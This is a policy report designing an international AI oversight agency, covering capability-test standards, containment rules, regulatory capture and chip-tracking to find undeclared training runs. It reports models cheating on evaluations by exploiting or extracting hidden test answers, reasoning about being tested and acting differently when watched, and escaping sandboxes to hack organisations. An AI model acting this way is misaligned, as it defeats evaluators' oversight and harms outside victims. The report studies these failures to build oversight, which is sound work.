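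It would be better to keep the Convention's rule and protect hosts' secrets through managed access. The rule does leave hosts exposed, because a frontier laboratory has secrets that competitors would pay a great deal for, and a rival government might request an inspection to see them. Some states would probably refuse to join on these terms, though they might accept a council that has to approve each inspection. But if members could block an inspection by skipping a meeting, the agency would offer very little assurance to anyone. Even a good voting rule won't make governments request inspections. In the Convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection.

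### Seven divisions and the four parts

Article III requires the secretariat to start with seven technical divisions. It gives little more than their names, so matching them to the four parts of this design takes some guesswork.

| Division in the ISIA draft | Closest part in this design |
|---|---|
| Chip Tracking and Manufacturing Safeguards | Compute office |
| Chip Use Verification Safeguards | Compute office, with the inspectorate for work on site |
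| Research Controls | No close match; the standards division could define restricted research |
| Information Consolidation | Compute office and inspectorate |
| Technical Reviews | Standards division |
| Administration and Finance | Shared services of the secretariat |
| Legal and Compliance | Shared services of the secretariat |

The compute office understandably gets the most detailed treatment, since the treaty works mainly by limiting compute. Inspectors have no division of their own, and their work would presumably fall to the two safeguards divisions. A separate inspection division would be safer, so that the people who maintain the chip register don't also check it for mistakes.

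The public accountability arm has no counterpart. The ISIA draft includes protected channels for whistleblowers, but these lead to the agency. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the agency keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation, in which case it informs the member states. Some of this secrecy is necessary, because the details of a training run could help others copy it. But people outside government could not tell whether the agency had looked into a complaint or ignored it.

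The founders should write the public accountability arm into the treaty itself and have the conference appoint its head. Under Article III, a future Director-General could create a public division but could also disband it, and a division that publishes the agency's mistakes would be at obvious risk.

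## The standards division: writing tests that an inspector can apply

A treaty might require extra safeguards for any model that can carry out serious cyberattacks. An inspector could do little with that requirement alone, because the company could deny that its model had the ability and there would be no agreed way to check. The standards division would have to turn the requirement into a procedure that two teams could follow separately and reach the same answer.

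The science behind such tests is weak. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Models quickly reach the top of the scale on most tests, testers often don't report the uncertainty in their results, and a certificate goes out of date when the developer changes the system. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), Britain's AI Security Institute has also warned that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. The division would still have to write binding standards and admit how provisional the results are.

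### What a standard has to specify

A usable standard needs at least eight elements:

- the hazard, meaning the harm it exists to prevent;
- the capability threshold at which the hazard becomes serious;
- the test;
- the harness;
- the elicitation effort, meaning the work that testers must put into drawing out the model's best performance;
- the scoring rule;
- the uncertainty that testers must report;
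- the duty that follows from the result.

If one is missing, a company and an inspector can both follow the text and still disagree about the result.

Developers already set their own thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and describes the corresponding safeguards. It therefore includes hazards, a threshold and a duty. But OpenAI defines "High", decides when a model has reached it, and can change the definition.

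### How the scoring rule and the harness change the answer

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

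METR worked out the time horizon in three ways. The last column below applies an invented threshold of 40 hours, about one working week.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Over a 40-hour threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

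The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but an inspector couldn't repeat the reasoning, and a rival government would have no reason to accept it.

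The standard has to set a separate rule for each hazard on how to score stolen answers. A stolen answer is not evidence that a model has the research skill to replace a team of researchers. But when the hazard is break-ins, extracting hidden code from a test environment ought to count, because it is a small break-in.

The harness can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which a model has to work out the rules and goals for itself. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. A duty that began at 80% would therefore apply to the model only if it were tested on the Provider Adapter harness.

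Astra's results also varied with reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts. On the Standard harness it scored 17.5% at the low setting and 62.7% at the maximum. With reasoning switched off it scored 35.2%, twice the low setting's score, so testers can't assume which setting is strongest. They can't judge by cost either, since the run without reasoning cost almost $50,000 and the run at the maximum setting cost about $26,000.

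OpenAI had already noticed the effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored badly on the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. A safety threshold should depend mainly on the model's best performance, because an attacker won't stick to a neutral harness. But if the agency tested models only on their developers' harnesses, a company that wanted a low score could supply a bad one. The testers should run both and compare the higher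 score with the threshold.

### Faulty questions, outgrown tests and models that notice

Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions for language models. An agency that used questions like these to judge biological risk might mark a model down for correct answers. Wording is another source of error. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the prompts can alter scores significantly, and METR suspects that the wording of its tasks affects how often models cheat.

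Even a good test may not last long. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, every frontier system it tested scored below 1% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra had a nearly perfect score on one of the two harnesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also claims that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench. Once a model reaches the top of the scale, the test can't show how far above the threshold it is, or whether the next model is more dangerous.

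The hardest problem is that models can tell when someone is testing them. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test transcripts from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. In the same year, Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, showed that this awareness changes how models act. The more aware models were of an evaluation, the fewer covert actions they took. In June 2026, METR observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment in GPT-5.6 Sol.

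This weakens an assumption behind most capability thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions may still be no use to a novice in a laboratory. Righetti's first claim holds only if the model performed as well as it could on the test. METR similarly says it would worry more if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. It adds that outsiders can't rule this out without deep access to a company's internal systems, which would be the inspectorate's responsibility.

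OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure that avoids some of this. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reported in November 2026 that he wants developers to compare models by perplexity and agree on limits they won't cross until researchers can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

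An inspector could calculate perplexity in an afternoon, without a harness or a task the model could cheat on. The agency would need to set a standard text and adjust for differences in how models split words into tokens. But the measure does not identify any particular hazard, and later training can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Perplexity would work better as an early warning during training than as a threshold for release. Pachocki himself proposed combining it with other measurements.

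### A specimen standard

The following standard is an illustration. No agency has adopted it, and all the numbers are assumptions.

| Clause | Specimen text: autonomous intrusion into computer networks |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A model breaks into networks and causes serious damage without human help, whether or not anyone told it to. |
| Models covered | Any model that its developer expects to match or exceed the strongest model already tested. |
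| Capability threshold | The model can take control of at least 20% of networks of the kind that a mid-sized hospital or water company runs. |
| Test | The division builds 100 different simulated networks and keeps them secret. The model makes one attempt at each, with a limit of 48 hours. |
| Harness | Testers run the whole test on the agency's standard harness and again on the developer's best one. The higher result decides. |
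| Elicitation effort | The developer supplies a version that doesn't refuse requests. Testers spend 15 working days improving prompts and tools on separate practice networks, where they try every reasoning setting. |
| Scoring rule | The model succeeds if it retrieves a marked file. An attack on the test system that reveals the file or changes the score also counts as a success. Testers report such attacks separately. |
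| Uncertainty | Testers report the number of successes and a 95% interval for each harness. The model is over the threshold if the upper end of either interval reaches 20%. |
| Test awareness | Testers read the model's reasoning and report how often it mentions a test. If it does so in more than 10 attempts on either harness, a low score can't clear it. |
| Duty if over | The developer tells the agency within 24 hours, keeps the model under the strictest containment, and doesn't release it until inspectors have confirmed the safeguards. |
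| Duty if under | The developer may proceed. Testers repeat the test after every major update and at least every six months. |
| Expiry | The test expires after 12 months, or as soon as a model succeeds on 90 networks. |

The uncertainty clause affects the result more than it appears to. With 100 networks, the upper end of the Wilson interval, a common measure of uncertainty, is 19.8% for 12 successes and 21.0% for 13. A model therefore crosses the 20% threshold at 13 successes, although its measured rate is only 13%. If the clause required the lower end of the interval to reach 20%, the model would need 28 successes.

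The choice between 13 and 28 depends on who carries the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil, in a proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review, want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove danger, and suggests tests that would convince almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a bioweapon. The specimen follows Miotti and Wasil. On a single run, a model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would score under the line only about once in 40 times. But a model with a true rate of 10%, half the threshold, would score over the line about once in five times, and more often when the higher of two runs decides. Companies would have some reason to complain about this. The best remedy is to build more networks, which costs money but narrows the interval.

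Nguyen and colleagues propose a different approach, in which a standards body certifies processes and continuous monitoring rather than one model on one benchmark at one time. The retests in the specimen partly address this. Process rules alone seem too weak for a treaty between rivals, because a company can keep excellent records while it builds a dangerous model. Still, a test result describes a model only at the time of the test, which is a good reason for the specimen never to use the word "safe". A low score only permits the developer to continue for up to six months.

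### Standards for containment

Capability tests also create a risk that the model will escape the test environment, as several OpenAI and Anthropic models did in 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, the OpenAI models were loose on the internet for several days before the company realised. Anthropic then reviewed its records and found that Claude models had hacked into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, starting in April. One model had uploaded malicious code to a software repository.

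On 13 October 2026 a group of scientists published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which now has 420 signatories. They make three recommendations:

1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should adopt high-assurance containment at once, and should start by airgapping the models, meaning that they disconnect them from the internet.
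2. An international body, set up in consultation with governments and experts, should standardise best practice for alignment and for containment that allows more access to the outside world than an airgap does. It should also record containment failures.
3. Organisations must report security incidents that involve a containment failure to that body, which should eventually make them public.

The second recommendation closely describes the standards division's job, while the public accountability arm would be responsible for the record of failures. The scientists acknowledge that the airgap is a temporary measure. They say researchers have only a limited ability to predict what a model will do, and that balancing access and restriction is a significant challenge.

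Containment is easier to inspect than capability, because inspectors can trace a cable or read a firewall's settings, whereas a model may behave differently when it detects a test. For example, the strictest level could require no network connection, no working passwords for outside systems, and a separate building or locked room. The next level down could allow traffic to a short list of approved sites through a monitored gateway. Because one escape went unnoticed for days, rules on detection time seem at least as important as rules on isolation. At both levels, the agency could plant a decoy, such as a fake password that triggers an alarm when a model uses it, and require staff to stop every copy of the model within 15 minutes of the alarm.

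Testers need to know how capable a model is before they can choose the right containment, but they have to test it in some environment to find out. They should therefore start with the strictest containment and loosen it after they have the result. However, a model with no internet connection can't download tools or practise against live services, so it may look weaker than it is. For the specimen, the division could avoid most of this problem by copying a large library of public software into the sealed environment.

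Not everyone accepts the scientists' case for a new body. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) notes that the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with two of the signatories, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, didn't sign. He has argued that the incidents primarily reflect engineering failures and don't show an existential risk. If he's right, the argument for containment standards gets stronger, because standards are quite good at preventing engineering failures. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, objected more directly, telling Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. It may be sufficient for companies within its reach, but it gives Washington no way to find out how carefully a Chinese laboratory isolates its models.

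American companies are meanwhile writing their own rules. Six signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. In December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also promised a process to ensure that models don't access systems "in unexpected ways". Unless the six coordinate, each auditor will check a different set of rules. A common containment standard is probably the first thing the division could offer that companies would use.

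### How other bodies adopt their rules

At ICAO, the aviation agency, a commission of technical experts prepares each standard and a council of 36 states adopts it by a two-thirds vote. The standard then takes effect unless a majority of all member states register disapproval, so no parliament has to ratify it. The weakness is that a state that can't comply may notify ICAO of the difference and continue as before. This works tolerably well in aviation because pilots and airlines can allow for differences they know about. In a treaty where rivals rely on each other's restraint, a notified difference from the United States or China could make the standard useless.

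The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through national standards bodies, and people from industry do much of the drafting. Their standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how a company should organise its responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews. A company can be certified under it without any outsider testing how dangerous its models are.

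The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was finished faster. Independent experts led the drafting, about a thousand participants commented, and the European Commission published the code in July 2025 after roughly ten months. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a simple way to show that it meets binding duties under the AI Act. Meta refused to sign. The safety chapter requires serious evaluation and elicitation, but it lets developers define their own risk levels, so it doesn't supply the most contested number in the specimen.

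| Body | Who drafts | Who decides | Usual time | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Technical experts and its commission | Council, by two thirds | About two years | States, unless they notify a difference |
| ISO/IEC | Committees of national experts, many from industry | National standards bodies | About three years | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts | Commission and member states assess it | About ten months | Companies that sign |
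| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Its own staff and members, presumably | Undecided | Unknown | Companies that join |
| Agency in this design (illustrative) | Standards division | Governing council | About five months | Every member state |

There is also an argument for having another body write all the standards. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said technical standards and verification need different institutions, and pointed to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) for the first and the IAEA for the second. Biometric Update reports that the ITU's security group has gone from eight work items on AI agents to 25 in a year, and that developing countries supplied most of the national delegations at its June meeting. The agency should borrow the ITU's work on how agents identify themselves and what records they leave. It should set danger thresholds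 itself, because the tests have to stay secret and inspectors need to be able to get a bad test replaced within weeks.

### Drafting, voting and expiry

Adoption in this agency could run as follows, with illustrative times:

1. The division drafts a standard in six weeks, with staff on loan from the national testing institutes. Companies may give evidence but may not draft.
2. Two teams spend four weeks applying the draft separately to the same model. If they disagree on whether it crosses the threshold, the draft goes back.
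3. The division publishes everything except the secret test material, takes comments for four weeks and answers them in public.
4. The governing council votes within two weeks. Adoption takes ten of the 15 seats.
5. The standard takes effect four weeks later unless a majority of all member states object.

This adds up to 20 weeks, very fast for an international body and only slightly shorter than the working life of ARC-AGI-3. The council should therefore vote on the hazard, the threshold and the duty, and leave the test items and the harness to the staff. If someone discovered another pair of settings that tripled scores, the division could change its harness that week and order retests without asking 15 governments. Heim and Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, argue for revising compute thresholds almost as quickly, every couple of months, while Miotti and Wasil propose a meeting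 at least once a year.

The Director-General could use the emergency power, within the limits proposed earlier, for anything that can't wait 20 weeks. That power should cover containment rules as well as capability thresholds.

Expiry dates force the division to replace tests that models have outgrown. But if the duty expired along with the test, six council members could abolish a standard by refusing to renew it, so only the test should expire. Until the council or the staff replaced the test, developers would have to treat any new model as over the threshold if it was at least as strong as the last model that exceeded it. Companies would then have a good reason to want a new test quickly.

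### Capture by companies

The industry's planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI best illustrates what could go wrong. OpenAI has confirmed only that it is working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The details come from unnamed people, who say in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the companies would create the authority without government oversight.

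This is weaker than what any of the three companies' leaders had asked for. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release from the first day, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded body under federal supervision, and Altman wanted an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator. The order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected, and officials told the three companies to reach agreement among themselves first.

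Parts of the plan would be useful to an agency, since the authority would write rules for reporting incidents, accredit independent auditors and define how companies should carry out their voluntary promises. But it would also set the criteria for which models need evaluation, and 李 reports a fear that developers of open-source models would struggle to take part in writing them. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination altogether and thinks each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Even if he is wrong about coordination, three companies shouldn't set the threshold that determines whether a fourth company's models need evaluation.

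Standards bodies are usually captured through their funding. Nguyen and colleagues compare a body funded by companies to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the firms whose products they rated. They would separate three functions: only neutral money would pay for defining "safe" and "tested", industry could pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. The agency should adopt the first rule without exceptions. Letting industry pay for testing equipment is riskier than it looks, because that equipment includes the harness, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show how much scores depend on it. Companies could pay for servers and software, but the division should keep control of the settings.

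Companies can also gain influence over evaluations through confidentiality. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that gave OpenAI's communications and legal teams the right to review and approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Under an agency standard, a company could have, say, ten days to ask the agency to remove trade secrets. The agency would decide, and the company would have no say over the result.

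Keeping an agency's staff independent of industry is harder than keeping its funding independent. The reported candidates for scientific adviser to the industry authority include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, although 李 cautions that the companies may not have approached everyone on the list. Few people can test frontier models well, so an agency that refused to hire anyone with industry ties would struggle to open. It could instead require staff to sell their shares in AI companies, keep them off cases involving a recent employer and make them wait before joining a company they had tested. Nguyen and colleagues want evaluation to become a stable profession with its own scholarships and careers, which would take longer but do more good.

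### Capture by states

A government might push for a threshold just above its own companies' best model and just below a rival's next one. It might also push for a weak test or deny testers access to models. Until October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models.

The two-thirds vote helps protect standards from a single powerful state, but not from a deal between several. A simpler safeguard is to publish the staff's draft beside the text the council adopts. If the staff proposed a threshold of 20% and the council chose 50%, everyone would see the change, and the council would have to explain it in writing. Governments could still overrule the experts, as they sometimes should, because how much risk to accept is a political question.

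Secrecy is more difficult, because a good test for bioweapons skill is partly a guide to making bioweapons, and a list of a model's best attacks would interest intelligence services. Nguyen and colleagues expect a body with early access to all frontier models to become one of the world's top targets for spies. They propose three tiers of results from the start: public ratings, confidential findings for the laboratory, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. Intelligence officers could supply information about threats but wouldn't write the tests.

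These tiers were designed for an American body and fit an international agency badly in one respect, since it has no single government to hold the classified tier. If the division gave the details to all its members, it would spread dangerous information, and if it gave them only to the host state, the others would have to trust a rival's account. A small group of the division's own staff, from several countries, could hold the details and tell members only whether the model crossed the threshold. Members would then be relying on the independence of perhaps a dozen people, which some governments will find very hard to accept.

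## The compute office: counting chips and finding large training runs

The standards division can test only the models it knows about, so a developer could avoid the tests by not declaring a training run. The compute office would look for large undeclared runs, mostly by keeping track of chips.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists who advise the Secretary-General, made the case for tracking compute in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Compute is hard to hide and easy to count, governments can restrict it, and a few companies make nearly all of the chips. Data and algorithms are much harder to track because anyone can copy them.

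Existing rules use compute too, but they rely on what companies report. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) looked at the arrangements in the EU and Britain and at an American order that has since lapsed, and found that none of the three had an independent technical means of checking the compute figures developers reported.

### From the lithography machine to the cloud customer

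The supply chain starts with ASML, the Dutch company that makes all of the world's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuits of the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates about 90% of those chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and TSMC dominates the packaging that joins the two. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this concentration makes production feasible to monitor, and that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips.

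After packaging, the chips spread out to server makers, data centres and cloud customers, and the office would have to deal with many more companies. The geography is still quite concentrated. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites estimates that the United States has roughly three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. (GPUs are the most common type of AI chip.)

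| Stage | What the office could record | Who holds the data now | How concentrated it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Each machine's serial number, buyer and location | ASML | One maker of EUV machines |
| Chip fabrication | Silicon wafers started and working chips produced | TSMC and other chipmakers | TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips |
| Memory | Memory stacks shipped, and to whom | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three makers |
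| Packaging | A serial number for every finished chip | Mainly TSMC | No alternative at a comparable scale |
| Servers | Which chips went into which server, and who bought it | Server makers, and chip designers such as Nvidia | Many more firms |
| Data centres | Chips on site, power supply and network links | Operators, utilities and planning authorities | Mostly in the United States and China |
| Cloud customers | Identity, chip-hours and purpose of large users | Cloud providers | 30 countries have public cloud regions with GPUs |

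The office could check the reports from each stage against one another. Suppose a chip needs eight stacks of memory, and the memory makers ship eight million stacks to the packaging plant. If the plant reports 900,000 finished chips, the office should ask what happened to the other 800,000 stacks, though scrap would explain some of them.

The packaging plant is probably the best place to open a chip's record, because a factory earlier in the chain may also be making phone chips, and later the chip could be in any of hundreds of buildings. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which proposes a treaty on superintelligence, would start slightly earlier, with memory and processor fabrication, and would also track EUV machines. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but the agency would have to assess each sale of chipmaking equipment for risk. A chip is typically useful for only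 a few years, while a country that built a chip industry and then left the treaty could keep producing chips for much longer.

TSMC's records would be little help with chips made in China. Ansari found that assessments of Chinese chipmaking vary widely, from "generations behind" in key areas to close to recent Western designs. Whichever is right, the office would need access to Chinese factories, which it could get only if China joined.

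Cloud providers already record which chips a customer uses, for how long and with what network, because they need this for billing. The UN's scientific advisers describe a reporting system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud provider would confirm the notification before supplying the chips. This could start soon, but it wouldn't cover a developer that owns its data centre.

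### The chip ledger

The office's main record would be a ledger for each declared site. For any period:

opening stock + receipts − transfers − retirements = expected stock

If the physical count is lower than the expected stock, some chips are missing. The figures below are invented and cover one data centre over three months.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 120,000 |
| Receipts | + 30,000 |
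| Transfers to other sites | − 12,000 |
| Retirements | − 3,000 |
| Expected stock | 135,000 |
| Counted stock | 133,600 |
| Gap | 1,400 |

The operator finds that 850 of the missing chips are at the manufacturer for repair and another 150 are in a lorry. Both groups should have been in the ledger as transfers. That leaves 400 chips unaccounted for.

The 400 chips are only 0.3% of the stock, and an ordinary company might write them off. Whether the office should worry depends on how much computing they can do. People who study compute usually measure chips in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of their top speed, 400 H100s would perform about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, which is over the treaty draft's limit for a training run. They would need about 20 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

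Small gaps can also add up. If a country had 20 sites and each lost 400 chips a quarter, it would be missing 32,000 chips after a year, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about three months. The office therefore has to total each member's gaps over time as well as check each site.

The IAEA keeps a similar account of nuclear material, where some discrepancy is normal because material sticks to pipes and every measurement has some error. Chips are whole objects with serial numbers, so there should be no discrepancy. But serial numbers can be faked, and a box's contents may not match its label, so the inspectorate would have to check samples on site.

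The treaty draft has several rules that would make the ledger easier to keep. Members submit their registers within 120 days of the treaty taking effect and update them at least every 90 days. They give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, so the agency can watch the move. A broken chip counts as a working one until the agency certifies its destruction. Without this last rule, a member could take chips off the ledger by listing them as scrap.

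Each transfer should also appear twice in the office's records, once when the chips leave and again when they arrive. Comparing the two entries takes little effort and would catch many mistakes, but the method depends on an accurate opening stock. If a member left 10,000 chips out of its first declaration, every later entry could still balance.

### The arithmetic of a training run

The office can turn a training run into something to look for with one formula:

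number of chips = total FLOP ÷ (speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that training actually achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other chips, so 40% is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days (8.64 million seconds) needs about 29,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second. At 1.4 kW per chip, including a share of the servers and cooling, they would draw about 40 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives a similar figure of about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kW each.

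For a training run on the scale of 2026, we assume 10^27 FLOP and a newer chip that performs 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and draws 2 kW, including its share of the facility's other power use. These are round numbers, and the chip figures are close to those of Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

| | 10^26 FLOP on older chips | 10^27 FLOP on newer chips |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, per chip | 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^15 |
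| Chips needed for 100 days at 40% utilisation | 29,000 | 116,000 |
| Power per chip | 1.4 kW | 2 kW |
| Total power | 40 MW | 230 MW |

Sites this large exist. *Google Omaha*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for its computers. A single run using the whole site at 40% utilisation would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 145 days. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which would perform almost 10^28 FLOP in 100 days.

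A developer could try to avoid attention by training more slowly. Spread over a year, the 10^27 run would need only about 32,000 of the newer chips and 63 MW. The developer might also use less precise numbers, because an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The treaty draft accounts for this by counting either the operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

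### The limits in the draft treaties

Proposals for an AI treaty differ by a factor of a thousand in the size of training run they would ban. The table converts cluster speeds into H100-equivalents, and most of its figures come from a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Proposal | Runs banned above | Runs to report or license above | Clusters covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence treaty draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitored above 16 H100-equivalents |
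| "Pause button" | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licensed above 100, banned above 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licensed above 1,000, banned above 100,000 |

The treaty draft sets its training limit deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by the draft's estimate, between 50 and 100 models were already above the limit by mid-2025. To stop people from building on those models, the draft also bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. The limit of 16 H100s is meant to leave hobbyists alone, since that many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

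Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call their scheme a "pause button". They want hardware that stops working when it reaches a FLOP limit or its licence runs out. A register would track chips from the factory to the user, and governments would limit chip production and exports. They concede that any fixed limit will go out of date and suggest regulators revise it whenever a model reaches a given test score with less compute than before. The standards division could supply those scores.

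The agency could begin without banning anything. As an illustrative assumption, its members would declare every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents and report every planned training run above 10^25 FLOP. These thresholds complement each other because a cluster just below the first would need about 289 days to reach the second. The EU's AI Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, so companies that sell in Europe already have a reason to track their training compute.

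### Looking for an undeclared data centre

The easiest way to find a data centre from above is to look for its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat but fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. It would usually need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are rare on a building that small. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like the rooftop equipment of a hospital or hotel.

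The first three columns below follow Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis. The times assume 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible signs | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Size and power supply make it hard to hide | 7 hours | 29 days | 289 days |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Unusually large cooling plant | 3 days | 289 days | 8 years |
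| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Looks like many commercial buildings | 29 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | None; fits in a 12-metre container | 289 days | 79 years | 790 years |

Satellite imagery looks promising for finding training runs at the 2026 frontier, because a site small enough to escape detection would take years to reach 10^27 FLOP. But the treaty draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, which a hidden site of 1,000 H100s could reach in a month. Imagery can't enforce a limit that low, so the draft has to rely on chip records, domestic police work and informants.

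The 10,000 line is also uncertain. It rests on one study, in which an image classifier found all the data centres above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. The limit on what satellites can detect is therefore 10 MW rather than a number of chips, and newer chips do more computing per megawatt. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW. At that ratio, a 10 MW site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents and could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over four months.

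Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although a site near the upper end would be difficult to keep secret. Electricity records would help if the utility cooperated, because a data centre draws roughly the same power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A state could also avoid the grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a government might be able to power a large site in secret.

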